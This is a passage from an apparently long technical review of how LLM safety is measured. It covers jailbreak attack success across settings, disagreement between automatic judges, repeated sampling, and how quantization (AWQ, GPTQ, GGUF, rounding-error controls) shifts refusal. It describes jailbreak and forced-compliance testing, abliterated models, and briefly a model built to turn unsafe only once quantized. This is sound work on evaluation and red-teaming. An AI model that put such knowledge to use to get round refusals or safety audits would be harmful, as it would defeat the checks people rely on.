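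The settings of an attack create a similar problem, because researchers may test many and publish only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that papers report three figures across all tested settings: the best success rate, the average rate, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. For one attack on Mistral-7B with nine settings and 100 requests, these were 69%, 39.7% and 88%. They argue that even the best rate understates what an attacker can actually do, because an attacker can try several settings.

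That answer is convincing, but the average and the combined share are harder to interpret. The average depends on how many poor settings the researchers include. A second attack on the same model had a best rate of 81% but an average of 15.9%, because most of its 36 settings hardly worked. The combined share grows as settings are added, but running one setting nine times would probably raise it too. Maple and colleagues don't report results for repeated runs of one setting, so some of the gap between 69% and 88% may come from extra attempts rather than the variety of settings.

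### Choosing a different judge

A judge that runs at temperature 0 may give repeatable verdicts, but another judge can still disagree with it. The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues covered eight attack methods and three models. One method ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but a Qwen3 judge ranked it last, at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely restated the request.

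*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. The judges disagreed on 112 of the replies, and the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 was more vulnerable than Llama 3 by one judge's scores (4.4% against 1.9%) and less vulnerable by another's (3.5% against 7.7%). A human reader saw little difference (4.2% against 5.0%). The cutoff also changed the results for a single judge, whose scores on a scale of 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% when a 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

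Repeated runs don't remove such differences between judges, because each judge tends to give the same verdicts every time. Larger effects are less likely to depend on the choice of judge. Under all eight judges, a second attack's success score was at least 58 points higher than the first's.

Judges' errors also accumulate when an attack makes many attempts, since each extra reply could be a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports 6,642 human labels for replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. According to the paper's counts, 5,205 of those labels were "harmless", although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. On a balanced selection of the flagged replies, four other judges did slightly better than chance on average. They would do better in an ordinary test, which would also include replies that the first judge had marked as safe. The study left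 those out, and most of them are plain refusals.

### Why the average can stay still

An older study seems to contradict Larsen, who found that an average of 16.8% of requests received mixed labels at a temperature of 0.7. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test with 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, which other researchers later used to score fine-tuned models. The study ran the test three times on 26 open-weight models at the same temperature as Larsen and found no significant variation in the share of requests fulfilled. Switching to greedy decoding changed the scores of six models by 1 to 5 points, in no consistent direction.

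Both results can be right, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model always refuses 300 of the 440 requests, always fulfils 52 and refuses the other 88 half the time. Over five runs, each of those 88 requests has a 94% chance of receiving mixed labels (1 − 2 × 0.5^5). About 82 requests would look inconsistent, or 19% of the test, which is close to Larsen's average at a temperature of 1.0.

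Any two runs would disagree on about half of the 88 borderline requests, so churn is 44 requests, or 10% of all requests. Around 22 of these change to refusal and 22 to compliance, so they largely cancel out in the refusal rate. The average number of refusals is 344, or 78.2%, with a standard deviation between runs of √(88 × 0.5 × 0.5), about 4.7 requests or 1.1 percentage points. Three runs could easily give 77%, 78% and 79%.

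The changes cancel out only if they are independent. If a stricter judge relabelled 44 refusals as compliance, churn would also be 10%, but the refusal rate would fall by the full 10 points. Counting a request as fulfilled if any of several replies complies has a similar effect, because it shifts nearly all the borderline requests toward compliance.

Smaller tests also vary more between runs. With the same mix of requests but only 50 in total, the standard deviation would be 3.2 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured the gap between refusal rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Repeating a test moved the gap by 1 to 6 points, about what one would expect from the calculation.

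Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise from sampling replies but not the noise from using a limited number of requests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) makes the same distinction for a programming test. In the example, if researchers drew a new set of 440 similar requests for every test, the score from a single run would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. Averaging more runs on each set would lower this to about 1.7 at best, so adding new requests would help more.

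However, repetition is essential for measuring rare failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared models on about 90 prompts, first with three replies per prompt at temperature 0 and then with many more, including at higher temperatures. Some models with similar scores in the short test had substantially different failure rates in the longer one.

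## Why audits of quantized chat models disagree about refusal

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that almost every widely used language model runs in quantized form, yet developers usually test the full-precision model and rarely recheck the compressed one. Researchers who have rechecked disagree about how quantization affects refusal. In one audit, the 4-bit method AWQ lowered a model's refusal rate by 62 percentage points, while in another it left attack success the same or lower in seven of nine models. Models differ in how well they tolerate rounding, but the audits also differed in how they scored replies and which program ran each version.

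### An audit with large losses

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer can skip safety tests if a quantized model still writes well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Forty are GGUF versions with 16 to about 2.5 bits per weight, and eleven are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ builds. Six of the 51 are baselines, which leaves 45 comparisons.

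The quality tests used 735 prompts per version, for tasks such as summarizing text, answering questions and writing code. BERTScore compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the two share, and a third score measures coherence. Of the 468 safety prompts, 220 tested refusal, some with plain harmful requests and some with jailbreaks, and the rest tested truthfulness and social bias.

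Kadadekar calls a combination a "hidden danger" if its BERTScore falls by no more than 2 points while refusal falls by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other four AWQ and GPTQ builds were of Qwen models, and their quality fell along with refusal, so a quality test would have given some warning.

Llama-3.2-1B had the largest losses, with refusal down 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, while its BERTScore rose by more than 8. The usual 4-bit GGUF setting, Q4_K_M, seemed harmless by comparison. The judged refusal rate changed by no more than 2.73 points in any of the six Q4_K_M builds, and the largest change was an increase.

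### Keywords and judges

These figures come from different scoring methods. The 62- and 68-point figures come from a program that searches replies for about 15 refusal phrases, while the 2.73 figure comes from a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. Kadadekar's research project, Banterhearts, gives both measures in two reports on the underlying data, *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) and *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026). The table shows changes from the baseline in percentage points.

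| Model and build | BERTScore | Refusal by keywords | Refusal by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S (about 3.5 bits) | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K (about 2.5 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
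| Llama-3.2-3B, Q4_K_M (about 4.85 bits) | −0.9 | −10.0 | 0.0 |

The judge's scores confirm the refusal losses for the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, but the losses for Llama-3.2-1B and phi-2 are a third to a half smaller than under keyword scoring. By the judge's scores, the two GGUF builds on Kadadekar's list, Q3_K_S and Q2_K, would no longer count as hidden dangers. The model in the last row meets the published rule under keyword scoring, although the paper doesn't list it. By the judge's scores, it refused every harmful prompt both before and after quantization.

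The remaining two hidden dangers are the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Mistral-7B, whose refusal rates fell by 16 and 12 points in the keyword count. Mistral tends to decline in hedged phrases that the keyword program misses. The program found refusals in 23.6% of the baseline's replies, while the judge found them in 91.3%. These drops could therefore reflect changes in wording as much as greater compliance.

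As a check, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies drawn from all 51 versions. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of the replies. Claude was stricter about harmful answers that came with a disclaimer, which would tend to make the losses larger. Kadadekar reports that the nine hidden dangers and a tenth, borderline case all stayed in the same category. However, the first judge's labels show falls of less than 10 points in three of these ten cases, so this can't mean that both judges' labels show a 10-point fall in every case.

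Claude's labels are also useful because Claude applied one standard to both the baseline and the quantized replies from the two Llama models. The judged losses for these models were calculated from different judges' labels. According to Banterhearts, a Qwen model labelled the baseline replies and Gemma labelled those of the AWQ and GPTQ builds.

An audit that reports attack success may disagree with one that reports refusal, even about identical replies. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6*, general-purpose judges scored whether a reply refused, while specialist safety classifiers scored the harm in the prompt and reply together. The two groups agreed less often than chance would predict.

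### The program that ran the model

Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions, including the baselines, in Ollama, which is based on llama.cpp. The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Python library, so comparing them with the baselines changes both the rounding and the software. For the two largest models, the baseline was an 8-bit build because Ollama offered no FP16 version.

The program used to run a model can make a large difference by itself. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) compared quantized versions of three small models in Ollama with FP16 versions in two other programs, vLLM and TGI. The FP16 versions scored 4 to 25 points lower on safety, whereas they should have scored higher if quantization were to blame. The report attributes the drop to chat templates, the text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A GGUF file contains its own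 template, which can differ from the original model's. vLLM and TGI both use the original template, and their results agreed 95.7% of the time.

Some of the AWQ and GPTQ results look more like an effect of changing software than of rounding. By the judge's labels, Llama-3.2-3B refused 100% of harmful prompts at every GGUF level, even at about 2.5 bits per weight. Its AWQ and GPTQ builds, at about 4 bits, refused 77.3% and 78.2%. It would be odd for rounding to cause almost the same loss in two different 4-bit methods but none at a much coarser level.

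The quality scores are just as odd. Llama-3.2-1B's ROUGE-L score rose by 26 points under AWQ and 27 under GPTQ. Rounding errors are unlikely to improve a model that much, especially by nearly the same amount under two methods, but a template that changed the length or format of its answers could. Banterhearts suggests that text scores rise because a model that complies with harmful requests writes longer and more fluent replies. But the quality tests used a separate set of ordinary tasks, so this compliance could not have raised those scores directly.

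The change of program can't explain every difference, because Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 75.5% of harmful prompts under AWQ and 62.3% under GPTQ, and both builds ran in Transformers. Banterhearts also states that every format received the same prompt templates, but it acknowledges that differences between the programs may have contributed to the results. Its explanation is that AWQ and GPTQ preserve the weights that matter most for ordinary text, which may not be the ones that produce refusals.

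Running the refusal test on the FP16 originals in Transformers would help settle the question. Kadadekar had already loaded these models for another part of the study. The safety tests took about 35 GPU-hours for 51 versions, so testing six more would have taken roughly four GPU-hours.

### Smaller effects in other audits

Most results from other audits of AWQ show much milder effects on refusal, which suggests that AWQ itself does not destroy it. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ versions at six temperatures. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. Attack success stayed the same or fell in the AWQ versions of seven models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

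Prasad and Pal conclude that 4-bit quantization is reasonable for well-aligned models, since SmolLM3-3B was the weakest before quantization. Kadadekar's results don't fit that pattern. According to the judge's labels, Llama-3.2-1B refused every harmful prompt at full precision, but it still had the largest losses. Model size may matter more than initial alignment, since both models are small.

Prasad and Pal used six judges and many replies, so one unusual judge or a few unlucky replies can't easily explain their results. But every 8-bit build used GPTQ and every 4-bit build used AWQ, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the number of bits. They also didn't test 4-bit GPTQ, which caused the largest loss Kadadekar found. Each model had only one AWQ build, so the SmolLM3-3B result could be due to a fault in that build.

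Temperature affected the consistency of replies more than quantization did. For vulnerable models, the study's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0, even when average attack success changed little. Combining quantization with a high temperature generally did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared four quantization methods on two models, in 24 settings. They selected 1,067 difficult prompts that a model might reasonably decline to answer, and a Gemma judge labelled each reply safe or unsafe. A safe reply need not be a refusal. The table gives the percentage of safe replies at 4 bits.

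| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |

QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded, was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AWQ and QUIK differ by 3.8 points for Llama and 6.8 for Mistral. With 1,067 prompts, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.2 and 1.7 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the reversal. The particular builds still could, since there was only one for each method and model. AWQ's loss of 1.7 points on Mistral could be due to chance.

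This audit has the best evidence on scoring, because five linguists also rated replies from four versions of the Llama model, and the judge agreed with the human ratings 92% of the time. One of the four was an "abliterated" model, altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The linguists rated 58.7% of its replies as safe, compared with 90.6% for the original, so the test can detect a large loss of safety.

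*Q-resafe* (2025) varies the data used during quantization as well as the rounding. Some of its tests use ordinary text, others use harmful examples, and some add fine-tuning. An increase in attack success under those conditions doesn't show how a standard AWQ or GPTQ build would behave. Someone can also exploit rounding by publishing a model that behaves safely until a user quantizes it.

Part of *Q-resafe* also uses 49 replies to each request, with different sampling settings. This reduces the influence of any single reply. But if one harmful reply counts as a success, the extra replies also raise the attack success rate, as in the repeated-sampling tests described earlier. The result then isn't comparable with one from an audit that uses a single greedy reply per request.

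### Damaged builds, small prompt sets and single runs

Some of Kadadekar's builds may be faulty. The GPTQ build of phi-2 refused only 3.2% of harmful prompts according to keyword matching and 41.9% according to the judge. The most common opening among its replies classed as refusals changed from "I'm sorry, but as" to "Answer 1: research and identify". A damaged build or the wrong prompt template could cause this. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B each lost about 13 BERTScore points, while the Q4_K_M build lost 2.6, which also suggests a problem beyond ordinary 4-bit rounding.

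A second build of each model, with different sample text or another tool, would show whether the losses recur. None of the large losses in Kadadekar's study has been confirmed this way. Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, described earlier, complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, while Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model refused less. Kaya also compared rounding with random noise of matched size, which tests more directly whether quantization itself has a consistent effect.

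Kharinaev and colleagues had human raters count gibberish separately from safe and unsafe replies. In a 2-bit QUIP# build of Llama, gibberish rose from 0.7% to 6.3% of replies and unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. Gibberish therefore accounted for only part of the fall in safe replies.

The test set has too few prompts to reliably detect Kadadekar's smaller losses in refusal. Banterhearts calculates that its tests can reliably detect changes of at least 18.3 points, but the hidden-danger rule requires only 10. Four of the nine hidden dangers, including both Mistral builds, fall below 18.3 points. The 220 prompts may also provide less information than their number suggests. They include 30 direct requests and 90 jailbreak versions, and if the jailbreaks reuse the same 30 requests, their results are not independent.

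The largest drops in refusal are much too big for this to matter. When refusals were identified by keywords, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B refused 25.5% of harmful prompts (95% interval 20.0% to 30.9%), while the original refused 93.6%.

Random variation between runs is an even less likely explanation for losses of this size. Kadadekar tested each version once with greedy decoding, and in the earlier experiments, changing the batching altered only a fraction of one percent of refusals. Repeated runs matter more for differences of a few points. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) averages attack success over three random seeds on one test of 939 harmful instructions. Averaging reduces sampling noise, but it can't reveal a faulty build, because all three runs use the same weights.

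### Whether quality scores can replace safety tests

Kadadekar's practical advice holds even if the change of program caused most of the losses in refusal. A developer who replaces a GGUF build with an AWQ build will often change programs too, and the quality scores did not show that refusal had fallen.

One of the arguments for that advice is weaker than it looks. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and calculated the correlation within each of the six models. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, the six signs would all match only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6), so about 35 of the 36 pairings would show mixed signs by chance. Most of these correlations are also calculated from only five to eight versions of a model, so they provide little evidence that quality and safety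 move in opposite directions in some models.

Other audits provide better evidence. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. They quantized the key-value cache, a model's temporary record of earlier tokens, instead of the weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 3%. No single number of bits was safe for every model.

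Kharinaev and colleagues also used SafetyBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour. The original Llama model and the abliterated one both scored 73.9%, so the test did not detect the difference in refusal. A model can evidently recognize the safe answer in a list and still comply with a harmful request.

Kadadekar also looked for internal warning signs in 17 FP16, AWQ and GPTQ versions of the models. The refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with declining a request, barely changed in any quantized version. Its similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, where 1 means identical. Changes in the model's uncertainty about the first token and in its general confidence didn't distinguish dangerous builds from the others either. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons,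 but this was equally true of the builds that kept refusing.

Comparing the refusals themselves worked better. Kadadekar combined four features of the refusals, including their length and the variety of their opening words, into one score. The score flagged all ten dangerous or borderline builds and placed 23 of the 45 comparisons in a low-risk group. Kadadekar chose the features and cutoff using the same data, so the score may do worse on other models. It also saves little work, because a developer must first send the model harmful prompts and identify its refusals, which is most of what a refusal test requires.

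## Testing whether 4-bit rounding differs from random noise

Differences in software and scoring explain some of the disagreement between audits of quantized models. Kaya tested two possible explanations for the rest. The first is that refusal is so delicate that any weight change of a certain size shifts a given model's refusal in the same direction. That direction would depend on the model, so audits of different models would disagree. The second is that the direction depends on the exact pattern of the rounding errors, so two 4-bit builds of the same model could move in opposite directions. To tell these apart, Kaya changed the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns, and checked whether refusal changed in the same way.

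The study covers the chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya registered the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry. All the runs took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

### Forced and free starts

In the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests, and Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. These tokens came from a copy of the same model without its tendency to refuse, and every build of a model continued from the same tokens. This setting tests how easily refusal fails once a reply has begun to comply. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and wrote the whole reply itself.

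Kaya used greedy decoding and stopped every reply at 128 tokens. A judge model assessed whether the content of each reply fulfilled the request, fully or in part. The main 4-bit build used plain round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights, the default in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers.

### The 8-bit comparison

Before testing 4-bit builds, Kaya needed to know how often labels change when a model has barely changed. Kaya used the 8-bit builds as this baseline, or null. To check that they were close to the originals, Kaya measured the probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The 8-bit builds differed from the originals by at most 0.002 nats per token, where a loss of 0.01 nats per token means that a typical token became about 1% less probable.

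Even so, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' forced-start replies matched the original's text exactly. The judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, while the rates of harmful output barely moved. Unstable hardware can't explain the changed labels, because when Kaya repeated 100 replies with the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, every token was the same. Many forced-start replies are probably so close to the boundary between complying and refusing that a tiny change can switch them from one to the other.

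*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports the same kind of result for two decision-making models. In llama.cpp, 8-bit builds changed 21 and 25 decisions, about 1% of the total, while the matching unquantized baseline changed none. An 8-bit build therefore does not behave identically to its original, even when it is equally safe on average.

At 4 bits, churn in Kaya's forced start rose to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Random sampling changes about as many labels. When Kaya sampled replies from the original Llama model twice, the labels differed on 18.9% of prompts. When Kaya sampled once from the original and once from the 4-bit build, they differed on 19.4%.

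### Two shifts in opposite directions

With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful after 4-bit rounding. According to the judge, the original continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit build on 24.2%, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Human labels gave an increase of 19.4 points, with a much wider interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

About five pairs of replies probably account for most of the larger figure, 19.4 points. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge had given the original and the 4-bit build different labels. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of these pairs and only the original in 9, a difference of only 4.4 points (25 of 562). The remaining 15 points come from small random samples of the other pairs. The judge had found both replies harmless in 393 pairs, and Kaya labelled 25 of these, so each one represents about 16 pairs, or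 2.8 points.

Kaya was also the only annotator. The labelling page hid which build had written each reply, but it showed the two replies side by side, so one judgement could influence the other. Another annotator might also treat unfinished replies differently, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached the length limit. The limit probably did not create the shift, because on a subset of 150 prompts the judge's labels showed a shift of 4.0 points with a 128-token limit and 6.0 points with a 384-token limit. Readers can therefore be fairly confident in the direction of the shift, but not in its size.

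The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, and its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 10.3 points. The 8-bit build's compliance fell by only 1.3 points, which is compatible with no change. The 4-bit drop disappeared when Kaya made the replies begin with "Sure, here is", so it depends on the model choosing its own opening.

Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2% in the 4-bit build, while its refusal rate on plain harmless requests hardly changed (17.2% and 16.8%). The 4-bit build did not get better at recognizing harm, and seems to refuse more often because of the jailbreak style. Kaya had not registered the comparison on jailbreak-style requests in advance and did not correct it for multiple tests, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

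Kaya first noticed the Llama effect on 200 development prompts, where the drop was 14.5 points, then confirmed it on the 400 new ones. The 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied with 10.0 points more of the development prompts but only 3.8 points more of the new ones, which was not significant after correction. Testing on new prompts matters because an audit that reports the largest of several shifts from one set of prompts will tend to overstate it.

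General damage to the models doesn't explain these results. Llama lost less likelihood at 4 bits than the other two models, yet had the largest free-start shift. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, reduced likelihood more than any other format that Kaya compared across all three models. But it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only −0.7 points in the forced start.

### Errors of the same size in other patterns

Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error (quantized weights minus original weights). In the earlier example group, the weights −0.80, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.03 became −0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the errors are 0, −0.04, +0.04 and −0.03. The table shows what each of Kaya's control builds would do to that group.

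| Build | Formula | Example weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | W | −0.80, 0.34, 0.26, 0.03 |
| Copy of the 4-bit build | W + E | −0.80, 0.30, 0.30, 0 |
| Mirror | W − E | −0.80, 0.38, 0.22, 0.06 |
| Shuffled | W + E in a random order | −0.76, 0.34, 0.23, −0.01 |
| Gaussian | W + random noise as large as E | −0.79, 0.40, 0.24, 0.03 |
| Half dose | W + ½E | −0.80, 0.32, 0.28, 0.015 |
| Double dose | W + 2E | −0.80, 0.26, 0.34, −0.03 |

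All the control builds are ordinary 16-bit models. The copy, W + E, adds the rounding error (E) to the original weights (W). Comparing it with the 4-bit build shows whether the rounding error alone reproduces that build's behaviour, without the 4-bit file format or the software that reads it.

The mirror changes every weight by the same amount as rounding, but in the opposite direction. If any change of this size makes Llama more cautious, the mirror would too. If the effect depends on the pattern of the rounding changes, the mirror should make Llama less cautious.

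The shuffled builds keep the same set of errors in each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights. The Gaussian builds keep only the overall size of the error in each row of a weight matrix. Kaya made three of each, using different random draws. The half and double doses show whether the effect grows steadily with the size of the error.

### Results and the decision rule

Kaya ran the controls in the two cases where a 4-bit build had shown a shift. A positive number in the table is the percentage-point increase in harmful output or compliance over the original. The likelihood loss is in nats per token.

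| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: shift | Likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B, free start: shift | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Copy, W + E | +4.8 | 0.144 | −10.7 | 0.038 |
| Mirror, W − E | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Three shuffled builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | 0.155 to 0.180 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | 0.066 to 0.069 |
| Three Gaussian builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | 0.138 to 0.178 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | 0.061 to 0.067 |
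| Half dose | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Double dose | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

The copies reproduced both shifts, although Kaya's first attempt with Qwen had seemed to fail. On 150 prompts, the copy shifted by only +0.7 points and the real build by +4.7, but that was too few prompts to tell the two apart. On all 562 prompts, the copy shifted by +4.8 points.

Under Kaya's decision rule, a shift counts as either the model's general lean or specific to the rounding error. It is the general lean if the random builds, on average, clearly move the same way as the real build and the mirror doesn't reverse the shift. It is specific to the rounding error if the mirror clearly reverses it, or if the average of the random builds is compatible with zero and the real build clearly differs from that average. "Clearly" means that the 95% interval excludes zero.

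The tests indicated that both shifts were specific to the rounding error, but neither mirror result was clear enough by itself, with intervals of −6.0 to 0.0 for Qwen and −0.2 to +7.8 for Llama. The conclusion depends on the random builds, which averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both compatible with zero. The real builds differed from these averages by +5.8 points for Qwen (3.0 to 8.7) and −9.1 points for Llama (−12.3 to −5.9).

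Comparing the real build with its mirror also splits each shift into two parts. Half the difference between them is the part that reverses when the error's sign is flipped. It is +4.6 points for Qwen and −7.0 for Llama, and both intervals exclude zero. Half their sum is the part that an error of this pattern would cause with either sign. For Llama this is −3.3 points, or about a third of the total shift, with an interval of −6.6 to 0.0. Llama may therefore generally tend to become more cautious when its weights change, in addition to the effect of this particular error.

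### Why half the error matters

Developers often check a quantized model by measuring how well it predicts text. Llama's half-dose build would probably pass such a check, because its log-likelihood fell by only 0.005 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 0.5%. But its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points (interval −9.2 to −2.2). Its likelihood loss was 13% of the full build's, while its change in compliance was 56% of the full build's.

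Llama's shift grew almost linearly with the dose, while the likelihood loss grew much faster. From half to full to double dose, the shift went from −5.8 to −10.3 to −17.8 points, and the loss went from 0.005 to 0.038 to 0.224, increasing about six to eight times at each step. This is roughly what one would expect when the test text consists of the original model's own replies, which the original already predicts about as well as possible. A small change in any direction does little harm at first, and the harm then grows faster than the change. Compliance is not at a peak or a trough in the original, so even a small change can move it. A likelihood check therefore becomes less useful as quantization improves, because the loss shrinks much faster than the change in refusal.

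No quantizer in ordinary use produces exactly half of this error, so the half-dose build is only an experimental model. It still shows that refusal can shift with almost no loss of likelihood.

Kaya also tested whether movement along the refusal direction described earlier could serve as an internal warning sign. In both models, the rounding error moved the internal state along this direction as expected, and the mirror moved it the other way. But MXFP4 moved Qwen's state nearly as far as the default build did (−0.61 against −0.80) without making the model more harmful. Llama's double dose produced the largest change in behaviour but moved the state the opposite way to the one expected. A developer therefore couldn't use this measurement in place of a refusal test.

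### Does rounding stand out from random errors?

Kaya's intervals account for the limited number of prompts but treat the six random errors as fixed, so they don't cover what a seventh might do. The six random shifts have a standard deviation of 2.1 points for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama, which puts the real builds 2.8 and 1.8 standard deviations from the random averages. If such shifts are normally distributed, another random error would produce one at least this far from the average about 5% of the time for Qwen and 15% for Llama, allowing for there being only six draws.

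Reversing and scaling the rounding error can't settle this question either. When any change to the weights is small enough, whatever its pattern, scaling it scales its effect roughly in proportion, and reversing it roughly reverses the effect. One Gaussian error made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, and the reverse of that error might well have made it more cautious. Kaya's "rounding-specific" therefore means that the shift depends on this particular error, not that rounding errors in general affect refusal more than random ones.

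Llama's shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift, and two of the three differed clearly from zero. The Gaussian builds averaged +2.5. Shuffling keeps large errors in the groups where rounding was coarse, while the Gaussian noise is equally strong along a whole row. Part of Llama's shift may therefore come from which groups have large errors rather than from the error on each individual weight. With three draws of each kind, the difference between the shuffled and Gaussian builds could also be chance.

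A similar experiment on another behaviour shows how much random draws can vary. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences from a copy instructed to prefer pandas. They measured how much more likely this model was than a control model to name the panda as its favourite animal. They quantized both models the same way, and the table shows the difference relative to its size at 16 bits, with separate figures for the two training seeds.

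| Version | Strength of the preference |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 8-bit HQQ | 1.10, 1.03 |
| 4-bit HQQ | 1.33, 1.40 |
| 4-bit HQQ error, reversed | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Same error, shuffle 1 | 0.93, 1.11 |
| Same error, shuffle 2 | 0.26, 0.22 |
| Same error, shuffle 3 | 1.52, 1.58 |
| Same error, shuffle 4 | 0.52, 0.86 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 0.27, 0.30 |

The errors of two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, differed in size by only about 4%, yet HQQ strengthened the preference and NF4 weakened it. (The comparable HQQ build, which like NF4 left the output layer at 16 bits, scored 1.23 and 1.30.) The effects of the shuffled errors varied even more. Shuffle 3 had a larger effect than HQQ, so for this preference the real rounding error looks like another draw from a very wide distribution. This supports Kaya's finding that the pattern of the error matters, and also shows that six random draws are too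 few to describe the effects that errors of a given size can have.

Refusal may be less sensitive than this, because developers train it on explicit examples. When Masud and Shefa trained models on text that openly expressed the same preference, its strength stayed between 0.64 and 1.19 under the same rearrangements. But these models had received much less training, and the smaller change to their weights could explain their stability.

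Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compared quantization with Gaussian noise in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the attack success rate from 10.7% to 21.0% and perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0. The mildest noise raised perplexity to 10.4 but attack success only to 14.7%. Rounding therefore harmed safety more than this noise did, and general prediction less. However, the noise did not match the rounding error in size, and the ranking depended on the judge. When Llama Guard was the judge, attack success was 22.3% with the strongest noise and 18.3% with 4-bit weights.

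Another approach is to treat rounding as noise and predict how many decisions it will change. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) does this for models that choose between two answers. If m is the full-precision model's margin in favour of its choice and σ is the typical size of the noise, the chance of a change is

P(change) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 16% when the margin equals σ, 2.3% at twice σ and 0.1% at three times σ. The formula overestimated the number of changes in reward models, which give each answer a score. But for Qwen2.5-3B acting as a judge after 4-bit round-to-nearest, it predicted 23.6% and the actual figure was 37.6%. Many changes occurred at margins of three to five times σ, where Gaussian noise would cause almost none. This is the same base model in which Kaya found a shift, so for this model at least, simple noise is a poor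 description of 4-bit rounding.

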